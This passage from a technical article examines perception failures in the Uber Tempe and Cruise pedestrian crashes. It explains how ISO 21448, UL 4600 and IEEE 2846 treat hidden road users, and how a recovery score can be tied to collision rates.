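In 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe on a dry road lit by street lamps, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Smart Cities Dive's 2019 summary of the investigation puts the vehicle's first detection of her at 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then changed its label for her several times, so it could not predict her path, and it recognised the emergency with only 1.2 seconds left. At 10 m/s, a vehicle travels 56 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 12 metres in 1.2 seconds, less than the 17.5 metres needed to stop in the earlier example.

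If the software starts a new track each time an object's label changes, it can lose useful history. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s moves 5.6 metres sideways over four seconds of observations, which makes it plain that they are crossing. A track restarted 0.2 seconds ago contains only about 0.3 metres of movement, not much more than the jitter of a lidar detector. A recovery benchmark would miss this failure because the pedestrian was observable throughout, so testers would have to check separately whether the software keeps the same track when a label changes.

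The evidence on the Cruise crash of October 2023 comes largely from a root-cause analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Koopman says the analysis was published with redactions. Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that Exponent found the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked the pedestrian. Koopman writes that the tracking became intermittent in the last two seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The two accounts may describe different moments.

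Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the pedestrian fell out of the lidar's view after the impact. The software briefly detected her legs in a camera image but did not classify or track her. It wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car pulled over at up to 7.7 miles per hour (3.4 m/s) instead of staying where it was. The software also did not detect that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

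If radar had no return from her either, she would have counted as unobservable from then on under the nuScenes-Permanence rules, although a camera could see her. A record of a pedestrian just in front of the vehicle would have been a good reason not to move. But the recall of 950 vehicles addressed a different fault. According to the description that NHTSA quotes, the collision-detection software could make the vehicle pull over when it should have remained stationary. A vehicle that stops after any serious impact is safe in this situation even if it has lost track of the pedestrian. A high recovery score would therefore not have revealed the fault, and better recovery was not the only way to prevent the injury.

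### What the standards ask for

Three standards bear on hidden road users, and none of them sets a minimum recovery rate or a maximum positional error.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the design can't handle the situation, such as a truck blocking the sensors' view. The developer has to identify these situations, test how the system behaves in them, and define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk.

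UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A recovery score can be part of that evidence, but the developer has to explain which claim in the argument it supports.

IEEE 2846 identifies the assumptions that a safety model needs to make about the reasonably foreseeable behaviour of other road users, including those who may be hidden. The limits on speed and acceleration in the left-turn example are assumptions of this kind. The standard does not specify values for these assumptions.

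To use a recovery score under any of these standards, a developer has to connect it to harm. A simple version of the calculation is

collisions per km = relevant hidden road users per km × share missed × share of misses that end in a collision

BeyondSight's recall was 0.62 for occlusions of up to two seconds, which means it missed 38%. If a vehicle encountered one relevant hidden road user per kilometre, it would have a collision about every 2,600 kilometres if one miss in 1,000 led to a collision, or about every 260,000 kilometres if one in 100,000 did. The recovery test measured only the 38% miss rate, and even that average includes parked cars and road users who were never in the vehicle's way.
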